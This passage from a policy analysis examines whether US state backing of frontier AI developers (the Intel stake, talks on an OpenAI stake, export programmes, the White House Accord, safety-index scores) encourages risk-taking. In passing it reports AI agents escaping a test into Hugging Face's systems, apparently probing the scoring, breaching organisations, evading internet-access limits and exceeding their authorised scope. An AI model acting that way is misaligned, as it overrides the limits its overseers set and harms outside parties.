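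This exemption makes expansion abroad more profitable for American companies and gives foreign governments a grievance, but it does not cover any losses. The bureau also warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the rule.

### The Intel deal

In August 2025, the Trump administration took nearly 10% of Intel in exchange for releasing about $8.9 billion that the government had already awarded the company. Intel had been awarded up to $11 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to expand American chip-making. It had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, and the administration had held back the rest.

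Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?* relays a WIRED report on how the deal came about. According to internal company notes, a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He also urged the board to consider how a friend in the administration could help the company, including with customers. The notes emerged in a lawsuit by a shareholder, Richard Paisner, who accuses the directors of giving in to extortion. Intel's lawyers respond that there was some negotiation and that the deal made the remaining grants available at once.

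If the notes are accurate, the only new thing Intel got was the prospect of official favour, which is not in any contract and which a later administration could ignore. The government gained a reason to keep Intel in business but little power over how the company is run, since it took no seat on the board. The news site SAN reports that the government may buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. That term protects American chip production, which officials could also preserve by letting Intel's shareholders lose everything and selling the factories to another American company.

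### From a "backstop" to a 5% stake

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025 that a federal "backstop", or government guarantee, could make it cheaper to borrow for AI chips. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point.

Sacks ruled out a bailout the next day, saying that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions.

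Altman's denial did not rule out other kinds of help. He said that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. In a letter to the White House on 27 October, the company had also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

With a credit of this kind, the government shares a company's losses as well as its costs. The rate for chip factories was due to rise to 35%. At that rate, if a company built a $100 million data centre that turned out to be worthless, the company would lose $65 million and the Treasury would lose $35 million. A government can therefore refuse to guarantee a developer's debts and still bear a large part of its losses.

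Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sent letters seeking assurances that taxpayers would not have to rescue OpenAI. In July 2026, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* reported early talks about public ownership. SAN put the 5% stake at nearly $43 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation at the time. Altman wanted Google, Meta, Anthropic and other American developers to contribute 5% each to a public fund, which would probably require an act of Congress.

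The president was open to the idea but did not commit to it. Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him telling TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that." TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reports that he flatly rejected nationalising the leading developers. CoinGape recounts that a source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

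OpenAI's offer was still a proposal in late November, when Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported that Trump was also open to owning part of Nvidia. By then, a higher valuation had raised the value of a 5% stake in OpenAI to $62.5 billion. OpenAI had also cut its latest fundraising target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion, amid investors' doubts about spending on AI infrastructure. If a private financing problem like this became severe, it would test Sacks's refusal.

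### What a public stake would change

A government stake alone does not make a developer bolder. In the worked illustration, the developer had 10 to win and 20 to lose. If its shareholders gave the state 5% of the company, they would have 9.5 to win and 19 to lose, and their best speed would still be 0.5. But if managers and lenders expected the government, as a shareholder, to cover 40% of the company's losses, the best speed would rise to 0.83, as it did with the written guarantee.

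Even a slight improvement in the chance of rescue could make the gift worthwhile for shareholders. Suppose they believe their company has an 80% chance of surviving a financial crisis and will be worthless if it fails. Giving the government a 5% stake pays for itself if the resulting goodwill raises the chance of survival to just over 84%. This calculation is not evidence of OpenAI's motives. Altman says a public stake is the best way to share the gains from AI.

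One argument for public ownership is that taxpayers already support many of these companies through grants and contracts. SAN reports that Lutnick argued the government should get shares in return for the money it had committed to Intel. Altman's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents an annual dividend. If AI makes a few companies extremely rich while replacing many workers, a similar fund would give those workers some of the proceeds.

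But it would not compensate them for a failure. Shares in OpenAI would be worth most if everything went well and perhaps nothing after a catastrophe, so the government could not count on them to pay victims or finance a rescue. Investments outside the AI industry would suit that purpose better.

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the concern that ownership could also make the government a worse regulator. If a safety rule reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with 5% of the company would lose $6.25 billion on paper. That is little compared with the federal budget, and the government already shares in every company's success by taxing its profits at 21%. But share prices are public, and an official who negotiated the stake might be unhappy to see the price fall after a regulator delays a model.

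A US regulator already decides whether to allow sales that earn the government money. Under a January 2026 rule, companies that receive approval to sell certain AI chips to China must give the government part of the proceeds, so the government forgoes that revenue when officials refuse a sale on security grounds. Mint estimates the share at 15–20%, while Attack of the Fanboy cites 15% on some chips and 25% on more advanced ones.

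Altman's fund would avoid one version of the conflict, because a government that owned 5% of every leading developer would have little financial reason to help OpenAI take customers from Anthropic. But the government would still lose money from a rule that slowed all of them down, and in Gan's model that kind of rule reduces the danger most.

The government could also take control without taking a share of the profits. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, federal officials obtained a "golden share" that lets them veto decisions such as plant closures. A golden share in a frontier developer might let officials block the release of a dangerous model, and the share would not lose value if they did. They might still hesitate to use the veto if they wanted the company to beat a foreign rival.

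Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to have more control and more of the profits. His bill would give it half of the voting shares in major AI companies. The government could then order a developer to slow down, but it would also gain or lose ten times as much from changes in the share price as it would with a 5% stake.

### State laws and legal liability

Developers could also gain if the federal government removed rules they have to follow. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. The president cannot repeal a state law by order, so a developer that ignored one would be betting on the courts or Congress to block it.

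None of this would stop an injured person from suing under ordinary liability law. The Federal Register notice says companies in the export programme receive no exemption from antitrust or any other law.

As introduced, Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which legislators considered in 2026, would go further by protecting frontier developers from liability for catastrophes, such as an event that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. A developer would qualify if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill.

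In the worked illustration, suppose that damages make up 10 of the 20 that the developer would lose in an accident, and lost business makes up the rest. If such a law removed the damages entirely, the developer would have 10 to lose and 10 to win. It would go at full speed, and its accident risk would rise from 5% to 20%.

The exception for recklessness would prevent some of that increase. If courts treated any speed above 0.6 as reckless, the developer would stop at 0.6 to keep its protection, and the accident risk would be 7.2%. The result depends on what speed the courts consider reckless, which would be hard to predict before the first case. Publishing a safety report is a much weaker condition, since a company can meet it by accurately describing poor precautions.

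### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord's name uses Trump's preferred term for AI, which he also ordered federal agencies to adopt. The Commerce Department now calls its scheme the American SI Exports Program.

The Accord covers internal controls, outside audits and security measures. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it also provides for a board committee and that Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee it. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

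The Accord has no penalty comparable to an insurer's refusal to pay a customer who did not fit a lock. A company that dismissed its auditor would face criticism, and perhaps the president's anger, but it would not automatically lose a contract or an export licence. In his interview with TIME, Trump threatened penalties for AI agents that go rogue, according to Stan, but companies can learn little from such a threat about what would trigger a penalty.

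Commerce could use the export programme to give the Accord some force. The department was due to open a second round on 30 November, for groups formed to pursue a particular foreign sale. If it accepted only developers that had passed an outside audit, a company that tested or guarded its models poorly would risk losing customers. The audit would have to examine those practices directly, because a check on paperwork would be as easy to satisfy as a duty to publish reports.

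### Support in other countries

France has gone further than the United States in investing directly in a developer. In September 2025, its state investment bank, Bpifrance, joined the French developer Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round. If Mistral failed, the bank would lose its money along with the other shareholders, but the investment does not oblige it to put in more.

Gulf states have money to invest and want American chips. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in xAI in February 2026, Nairametrics reports. In November, Washington agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). A developer with investors or customers in the Gulf may be able to seek help from a government there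 if Washington refuses, although that government's AI plans may depend on American export licences.

In April 2025 India's government chose the start-up Sarvam to build an Indian language model and helped with its costs by giving it access to subsidised computing power. Britain has offered still less protection. The memorandum of understanding its government signed with OpenAI in July 2025 creates no legal obligations.

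China controls whether its developers may expand abroad. In October 2026, Chinese state media said that Beijing had cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas, according to Stan. Permission gives the companies access to more customers, but also a reason to avoid displeasing the officials who could refuse it next time.

### Who bears the losses

The most important legal protection for the owners of a frontier developer is limited liability, a rule much older than AI. Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not have to pay its remaining debts. The shareholders of every large company have this protection, whether or not the government has singled the company out as a champion.

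The government is legally required to cover few of a developer's own losses. The Pentagon must pay for work it has ordered, and EXIM must repay a lender whose loan it has guaranteed. Neither obligation would save a developer that had borrowed too much. OpenAI's lenders could rely only on a belief that Sacks or his successor would drop the opposition to a rescue.

Developers can also hope that American officials will argue against a foreign ban, or that federal agencies will decline to enforce a rule against a company they want to succeed, but no document obliges them to do either. These hopes could still affect safety more than any contract in the table. Official leniency seems to have affected safety at politically connected Chinese companies.

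No government has promised to compensate a developer that loses the race. A company that spends heavily and finishes second bears that loss itself, so it has a strong reason to hurry even with generous state backing.

Victims of an AI catastrophe have the least protection. They would have to sue the developer, share whatever assets it had left with its other creditors, and ask Congress for the rest, whereas American law already sets out who pays after a nuclear accident.

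## How state-backed AI developers have behaved

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the four developers that signed Pentagon contracts in 2025, had weakened or dropped promises to stop work if their models became too dangerous. Meta had done the same without one of those contracts, so the contracts cannot be the whole explanation.

If state backing emboldens a developer, the developer should take more risk after the backing arrives than before. Its risk-taking should also rise by more than that of developers without backing, and its decision-makers should mention the backing, at least in private, as a reason for accepting the risk.

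Each of these tests can mislead. A developer that hurries after receiving support may be reacting to a rival's release of a better model. Comparing it with other developers helps with that problem, but the comparison will understate the effect of support if backing one company also pushes its competitors to take more risks, as the banking models predict. As for stated reasons, an executive who admits to relying on taxpayers is probably telling the truth, but others may rely on them without saying so.

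### OpenAI's spending commitments

By November 2025, OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mainly on computing power. That is roughly $175 billion a year, nearly nine times its annualised revenue of $20 billion. Senator Warren, who sought assurances against a bailout, set out the figures in a letter to Altman (Warren 2026). OpenAI forecast revenue of $30 billion in 2026, $60 billion in 2027, $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030, and expected no profit before 2030.

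Warren estimates that OpenAI's commitments exceed its expected revenue by up to $300 billion. She assumes revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, a total of $1.1 trillion. Adding the $90 billion forecast for 2026 and 2027 would narrow the gap to $210 billion. But she also counts all revenue as available for these deals, although OpenAI has staff and other bills to pay. Sales have since exceeded the forecast. The Business Times reported in August 2026 that annualised revenue was above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*).

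OpenAI also stands to lose much less than $1.4 trillion. Leicht points out that much of the industry's planned spending consists of forward commitments for unbuilt data centres and unshipped chips. Friar has said OpenAI could pull back on investment if it needed to break even. OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, which left comparatively little debt on its own balance sheet. If OpenAI got into financial trouble, a good part of the loss would therefore fall on suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave, and on their lenders, even without any help from the state.

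The timing of OpenAI's deals provides little evidence that state backing emboldened it. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" to support companies building AI infrastructure. It made its big deals with Nvidia and Microsoft that September and October, when it had received no federal loan or guarantee. OpenAI might still have been counting on one, in which case Sacks's refusal in November should have made it more cautious.

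OpenAI kept expanding. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, reported in July 2026 that Nvidia was considering a guarantee for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, plus $350 billion of finance for chips. Either OpenAI had not been expanding in the hope of a federal rescue, or it did not believe the refusal.

Comparing OpenAI with other companies doesn't show that state backing caused its risk-taking either. Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract with the same maximum value as OpenAI's, yet the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Anthropic was on track to make a profit much sooner than OpenAI. CoreWeave, which doesn't train frontier models, owes about $50 billion. The AI industry had raised $300 billion of high-grade debt in 2026 by late October, roughly triple the total for 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, SpaceX Detail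 New Financing Plans as Capital Squeeze Hits AI Industry*.

OpenAI says it is spending because it expects demand for AI to grow. Friar came closest to giving state support as a reason when she mentioned a "backstop", but she was describing help that OpenAI would have liked. An internal plan that assumed such help would be much stronger evidence, but none has become public.

### Whether lenders expect a rescue

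Lenders have money at stake, so their terms may be more informative than executives' denials. An implicit guarantee should make borrowing cheaper than the borrower's own finances would justify. If p is the yearly chance of default, d is the share of the loan that a lender loses in a default, and q is the chance that the government pays instead, a lender needs extra interest of about

p × d × (1 − q)

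to break even. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of defaulting each year and its lenders would lose 60% of their money. Without hope of a rescue, they need 3 percentage points of extra interest. If they see an even chance of a rescue, 1.5 points will do, which saves the developer $1.5 billion a year on $100 billion of debt.

Lenders would also accept 1.5 points if they expected no rescue but thought the chance of default was only 2.5%, so a researcher measuring the guarantee needs a separate estimate of how risky the borrower would be on its own.

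For banks, rating agencies publish estimates of how likely a government rescue is. Researchers can also compare similar borrowers with different chances of rescue, or track how lenders' terms change after news such as Sacks's refusal of a bailout. Leicht argues that the "backstop" episode removed a useful ambiguity for OpenAI about whether the government would rescue it. If so, anyone lending in the hope of a rescue should have charged more afterwards.

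Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for a frontier developer, and there is very little data on which to base one. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet have the credit ratings they wanted. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported that their bankers were pressing for investment-grade ratings, which mark a borrower as fairly unlikely to default. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* objects that a high share price reassures lenders but can't be used to repay them, and that neither company yet has much free cash flow.

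SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the nearest thing to a frontier developer with public borrowing costs. It paid up to 6.65% on its first bonds in June. *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that by late October it was paying as much as 8.75% on part of a $40 billion private financing. The two kinds of debt differ, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with AI. SpaceX has investment-grade ratings despite making losses, but its cash gives lenders reason enough to trust it without a government guarantee. GlobalCapital notes that it had $94 billion of cash against $66 billion of liabilities.

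Credit default swaps on OpenAI's suppliers offer another indirect view. These contracts pay out if a borrower defaults, and their price is a yearly percentage of the debt they insure. In October 2026 the price for Oracle reached a record 2.88%, according to The Standard's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*. For CoreWeave it was about 12%, and some of its bonds yielded 15% to 16%, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*. If bondholders would lose 60% in a default, those prices imply a yearly chance of default of about 5% for Oracle and 20% for CoreWeave. Both estimates are probably too high, because sellers also charge extra for taking on the risk.

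A rescue of OpenAI would help both suppliers by keeping one of their largest customers in business. If investors were confident of a rescue, they would have less reason to charge this much, though CoreWeave could fail for other reasons. Lenders have also been sorting AI borrowers by their ability to pay. Morgan Stanley analysts cited by The Daily Upside see Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft as the companies that can withstand higher borrowing costs. A blanket federal guarantee would have given lenders less reason to sort borrowers this way.

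This evidence doesn't rule out that lenders have a faint hope of a federal rescue. Without that hope, insurance against a CoreWeave default might have cost 14% instead of 12%. If OpenAI starts to borrow at low rates, a guarantee from Nvidia could also explain it, since a lender with that guarantee would accept a low rate whether or not it expected a federal rescue. OpenAI's partners were discussing such a guarantee, which suggests that lenders wanted more than implicit federal backing.

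### Support and conduct on one timeline

A developer's safety conduct has no price, so the evidence consists of policies, incidents and decisions about releases.

| Date | Government action | Developers' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | Pentagon contracts for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | – |
| September–October 2025 | – | OpenAI signs some of its largest computing deals |
| November 2025 | White House rules out a bailout | OpenAI disowns the "backstop" remark |
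| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | – |
| Early 2026 | Pentagon breaks with Anthropic; OpenAI agrees to supply classified networks | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause |
| April 2026 | – | Anthropic limits its Mythos model to a few trusted organisations |
| June 2026 | Temporary restrictions on an Anthropic model | – |
| July 2026 | Talks about a public stake in OpenAI | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
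| August 2026 | – | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training |
| September 2026 | White House Accord | OpenAI starts to release GPT-6 Astra, pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November 2026 | First 33 export consortia; "national champions" plan | – |

The export consortia and the champions plan came last, so they cannot have caused the earlier conduct unless developers were counting on them. Developers may have been, because the administration had announced the initiative about a year before (Hindustan Times, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*). If they were not, the support that came early enough to affect their conduct was mostly defence work and the order against state laws.

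Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest case of a developer deciding to accept more risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must have as its models become more capable. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), by the news site Semafor, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that pausing alone achieves little if less careful developers carry on.

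Anthropic cited its competitors, not state support, as the reason for the change. OpenAI had similarly weakened its safety commitments in April 2025, before it signed its Pentagon contract. Its updated Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, was a failure of containment. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, when they got out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

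OpenAI had more government work by then than a year earlier, so the incident fits the timing test, but it fails the comparison with Anthropic. Later that month Anthropic, which had already fallen out with the Pentagon, disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Both companies were giving very capable models dangerous tasks, which seems enough to explain both sets of incidents.

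The companies' next steps look more cautious. In August OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

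Shelving a flagship model is expensive for a company trying to raise money, and a company that felt safe from the consequences of an accident would have less reason to do it. But OpenAI acted after its agents had already caused harm and embarrassment. Between the two pauses, it also began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical", the top level of its own cyber risk scale, although it restricted access to the most dangerous abilities. The pauses show that state backing had not made OpenAI indifferent to risk, but the timeline does not show whether it would have paused sooner without that backing.

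### Independent safety ratings

Incidents depend partly on luck, so it helps to score the companies' precautions directly. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit focused on large-scale risks, has a panel of experts grade the leading developers about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) appeared in December, shortly before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July and uses a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

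| Developer | Defence work | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Contract from 2025, lost in early 2026 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | Contract from 2025, classified work added in early 2026 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | Contract from 2025 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | Contract from 2025 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Meta | None of the four 2025 contracts | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |

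These changes give only limited support to emboldenment. All four contractors' scores fell while Meta's improved, but xAI accounts for most of the decline, and the other three fell by an average of 0.04. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no Pentagon contract, fell by 0.55, slightly more than xAI. Not answering the institute's questionnaire may also account for part of a low score. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that xAI and DeepSeek did not answer it.

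The two editions are not quite comparable either. The institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use to the 35 it had used before, so a developer could lose marks for accepting defence work even if it tested its models as carefully as ever. Reviewers chose their own weights, and they considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so the scores don't reflect the Hugging Face intrusion or anything after it. Since all four contracts began in 2025, neither edition shows what those developers were like beforehand.

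The reviewers' comments are more informative than the scores. The reviewers wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all retreated from pledges to pause, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, described the companies as "sprinting toward a cliff" in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute clearly has a view about how fast AI should develop, but the panel of outside experts gave the grades.

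The French company Mistral, in which the state investment bank holds shares, came last of the nine companies in the index, with a score of 0.33. It had not been scored before, so nobody can say whether its precautions got worse after the investment. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach, which is to publish models for anyone to download and modify.

### Anthropic before and after the Pentagon dispute

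Anthropic is the only leading American developer to have lost major state support so publicly. It refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and lost its contract as a result. If the contract had been leading Anthropic to take more risks, the company should have become more careful afterwards, at least relative to OpenAI, which took on classified work at about the same time.

Between the two editions of the index, Anthropic's score fell by 0.01 and OpenAI's by 0.03. The difference is in the predicted direction but tiny. If the six areas of the index count equally, a company's total falls by about 0.007 when one of the seven reviewers marks it a third of a grade lower in one area. Three such decisions would be enough to produce the difference.

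Anthropic has been cautious in some cases and less so in others. In February it weakened its pledge to pause, but in April it withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's ability to find security flaws. In June it released Fable 5, a version of the same technology with added safeguards. Within days, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it.

Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret, because Anthropic lost its contract over its position on safety, the same trait a researcher would want to measure afterwards. The German savings banks, by contrast, lost their guarantee for reasons unrelated to their lending.

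Anthropic also didn't lose much money. GlobalCapital puts its annualised revenue for July at $65 billion, so the contract's whole $200 million ceiling was worth little more than one day's sales. The Pentagon also penalised Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, and a penalised company may become careful for fear of further penalties. The break was never complete, since Anthropic signed the White House Accord in September and the Wall Street Journal's November story named it among the future national champions.

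Anthropic rewrote its policy during the same few weeks in which its relations with the Pentagon broke down, so a comparison of its conduct before and after the dispute also includes the effect of the new policy. Its revenue rose about sevenfold over roughly the same period, from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and growth that large changes a company more than losing one customer does.

### Competition, China and selection

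Commercial competition explains more of this record than state backing does. It explains why Meta weakened its pledge along with the Pentagon's contractors, and developers themselves give it as their reason. It also fits the results of the race experiment, in which players chose Unsafe more often after a rival had done so. OpenAI's and Anthropic's need for money adds to the pressure. GlobalCapital cites sceptics who doubt that either company can break even soon, because their computing costs are rising about as fast as their revenue, while Chinese developers offer cheaper models.

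State backing could still increase competition by speeding up OpenAI, which would make Anthropic less willing to pause. So far, the sums look too small to have that effect.

The argument about China is harder to separate from state backing. A developer that believes a slowdown would give Chinese companies the lead has a reason to hurry even if it never receives a government contract. Officials who share that belief have a reason to support the developer. Backing and haste would then appear together because both come from the same belief, even if neither caused the other.

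State backing has clearly shaped what developers say about pausing. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify, and none offered to stop first.

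The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, warns in *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) that the wish to stay ahead of China may make concerns about misuse and loss of control a lower priority. It also warns that pausing until every such risk is resolved would have strategic disadvantages.

The third difficulty is selection. The Pentagon chose four of the strongest developers in the country, and strong developers build larger data centres and reach dangerous capabilities sooner, with or without a contract. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that Commerce's programme will simply approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway. If they are right, a later study will find that the chosen companies expanded abroad faster than the rest, even though the programme did not cause the difference. The programme would have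 wasted public effort without emboldening the companies.

### When the government holds a developer back

A government can also make the developers it supports more cautious. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5 under its export controls. AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, names the model as Mythos and says the order barred Anthropic from releasing it to foreigners from 12 June until the administration lifted the ban on 30 June. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI reportedly delayed the launch of GPT-5.6, the generation that includes Sol, at the US government's request.

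These episodes suggest that government favour does not leave developers free to do as they like. Both OpenAI, which was in favour at the Pentagon, and Anthropic, which was not, had to hold back a model. A company that hopes for contracts and export licences also has good reason to wait when officials ask it to, even if they cannot legally require it to.

The restrictions were narrow, though. According to AFP, the June order restricted who could use the model, and it lasted 18 days. An order like that may keep a dangerous tool from a foreign adversary, but it does not make the developer test the next model more thoroughly or contain its agents better. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face weeks later.

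Governments can influence those practices as customers. CNAS argues that government and business buyers tend to be more risk-averse than consumers, who often cannot tell how safe a product is. A developer that earns much of its income from such buyers should therefore invest more in safety and security. CNAS recommends that governments use their purchasing to ask for both. It worries more about models that developers use only internally, where no customer can complain and officials may not know what is happening.

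The Pentagon has not behaved much like this cautious buyer, since it wanted Anthropic to remove limits on the use of its models. A military buyer may care a lot about whether a model is reliable and hard to hack, but much less about harm to people outside its own forces. The developer may not find out how its model was used. Interviewers pressed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

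In China, regulation seems to put some of the pressure on developers that cautious buyers might apply elsewhere. The institute's reviewers wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected the rules these companies operate under, since none had published its own safety framework. All three still scored below 1, so regulation had not made up for the companies' own lack of effort.

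The government can more easily restrain a developer, or refuse to rescue it, when capable models are available from other developers. CNAS warns that if any one provider became too big to fail, the government would lose some of its ability to protect national security.

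## Cases of governments drawn into developers' disputes

A government that backs a developer may be drawn into its disputes, even if the backing never makes the developer more reckless. If a foreign regulator fines the company, or one of its models breaks into a ministry's computers, the home government must decide whether to side with the company. American officials faced several such decisions between December 2025 and November 2026. They often sided with the company, but that alone does not show that anyone trapped them into doing so.

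### When a dispute counts as entrapment

A government has been entrapped only if the developer started the dispute, joining it harmed the government, and the government would otherwise have stayed out.

Suppose an American developer releases a model in India after regulators there have told it not to, and India responds by banning the company and suspending trade talks with the United States. If Washington badly wants the talks but retaliates anyway because its armed forces rely on the developer's models, the developer has entrapped it. If Washington retaliates because it was already looking for an excuse to end the talks, it has taken the same action but used the dispute for its own policy.

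The government's preference is the hardest part to establish. Useful evidence includes what officials said before the dispute began, whether they support other companies in the same position, and whether they tried to hold the developer back. The developer's intentions matter less, because an accident can draw in a protector just as well as a deliberate risk can, though Onea's "classic" entrapment requires the protégé to take the risk deliberately.

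None of the four disputes below meets the whole standard.

| Dispute | Did the company start it? | What did joining cost the US government? | Would it otherwise have stayed out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fine on X | Yes, if the EU's findings are right | Little so far | Probably not; it already opposed this kind of regulation |
| Lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines | Yes, if the plaintiffs are right | Little so far | No sign of reluctance |
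| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | Yes, by accident | Nothing | It seems to have stayed out |
| Removal of Nvidia's chief executive | Yes, through his conduct | Criticism from both parties and a wider inquiry | No; the president volunteered |

### The European fine on X

X, Elon Musk's social network, belongs to the same group of companies as xAI, which makes the Grok models. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on how online platforms treat their users. Thubron (2025), in *Musk goes full Musk after X gets hit*, lists three breaches, none of which concerned Grok: X sold blue checkmarks in a way that could deceive users, kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements, and failed to give researchers access to public data.

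Musk replied that the EU should be abolished. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on "all American tech platforms". Later that month, according to *Looney Tunes* (2026), published by the conservative site Townhall, the administration barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of advancing foreign censorship of American speakers and companies. *Looney Tunes* also reported in January that Britain, Canada and Australia were considering bans on X. Bans would have cost the company far more than a fine and put more pressure on Washington to respond.

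In September 2026 the Justice Department asked the EU's General Court to let it support X's challenge to the fine. The department said the fine could significantly affect other American companies that provide digital services in Europe.

This support has done the American government little harm so far. A Commission spokesman, quoted in Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, said he did not expect the case to affect wider relations, including talks on tariffs. The Justice Department could still lose in public, and European officials may be less helpful on other matters if the American government bars them.

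The case more clearly fails to show that the government preferred Musk's company to others. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, ten months before the fine on Musk's company, Vice-President JD Vance warned European governments against regulation that might slow Western AI development. President Trump also reacted strongly when the EU fined Google about $1 billion in July 2026. He threatened new tariffs and an investigation under Section 301, an American law on unfair foreign trade practices, according to Gulf News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026). The EU fined Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, over its search rankings and its limits on how businesses steer customers to other offers, as Campbell explains in *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine* (2026).

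American politicians also turned the dispute over X into one about free speech. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee called the Commission's reasoning a pretext for censorship. Jackson and Szóka (2026), in *How the House Judiciary GOP Misread Europe's €120 million X Decision*, compared that charge with the Commission's decision and found that none of the three breaches depended on what users had posted. They add that the law gives the Commission no power to punish lawful speech. The mismatch suggests that the politicians were already pursuing a campaign of their own. X may still have influenced their arguments, since Jackson and Szóka note that the committee's Republicans repeated some of its complaints about the investigation.

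### xAI's gas turbines

In the United States, the civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups sued over dozens of gas turbines that power xAI's $20 billion data centre in Mississippi. They allege that xAI runs the turbines without a permit, in breach of the federal Clean Air Act, and endangers people in nearby homes, schools and churches. In July 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to let it intervene on xAI's side, according to Boston 25 News.

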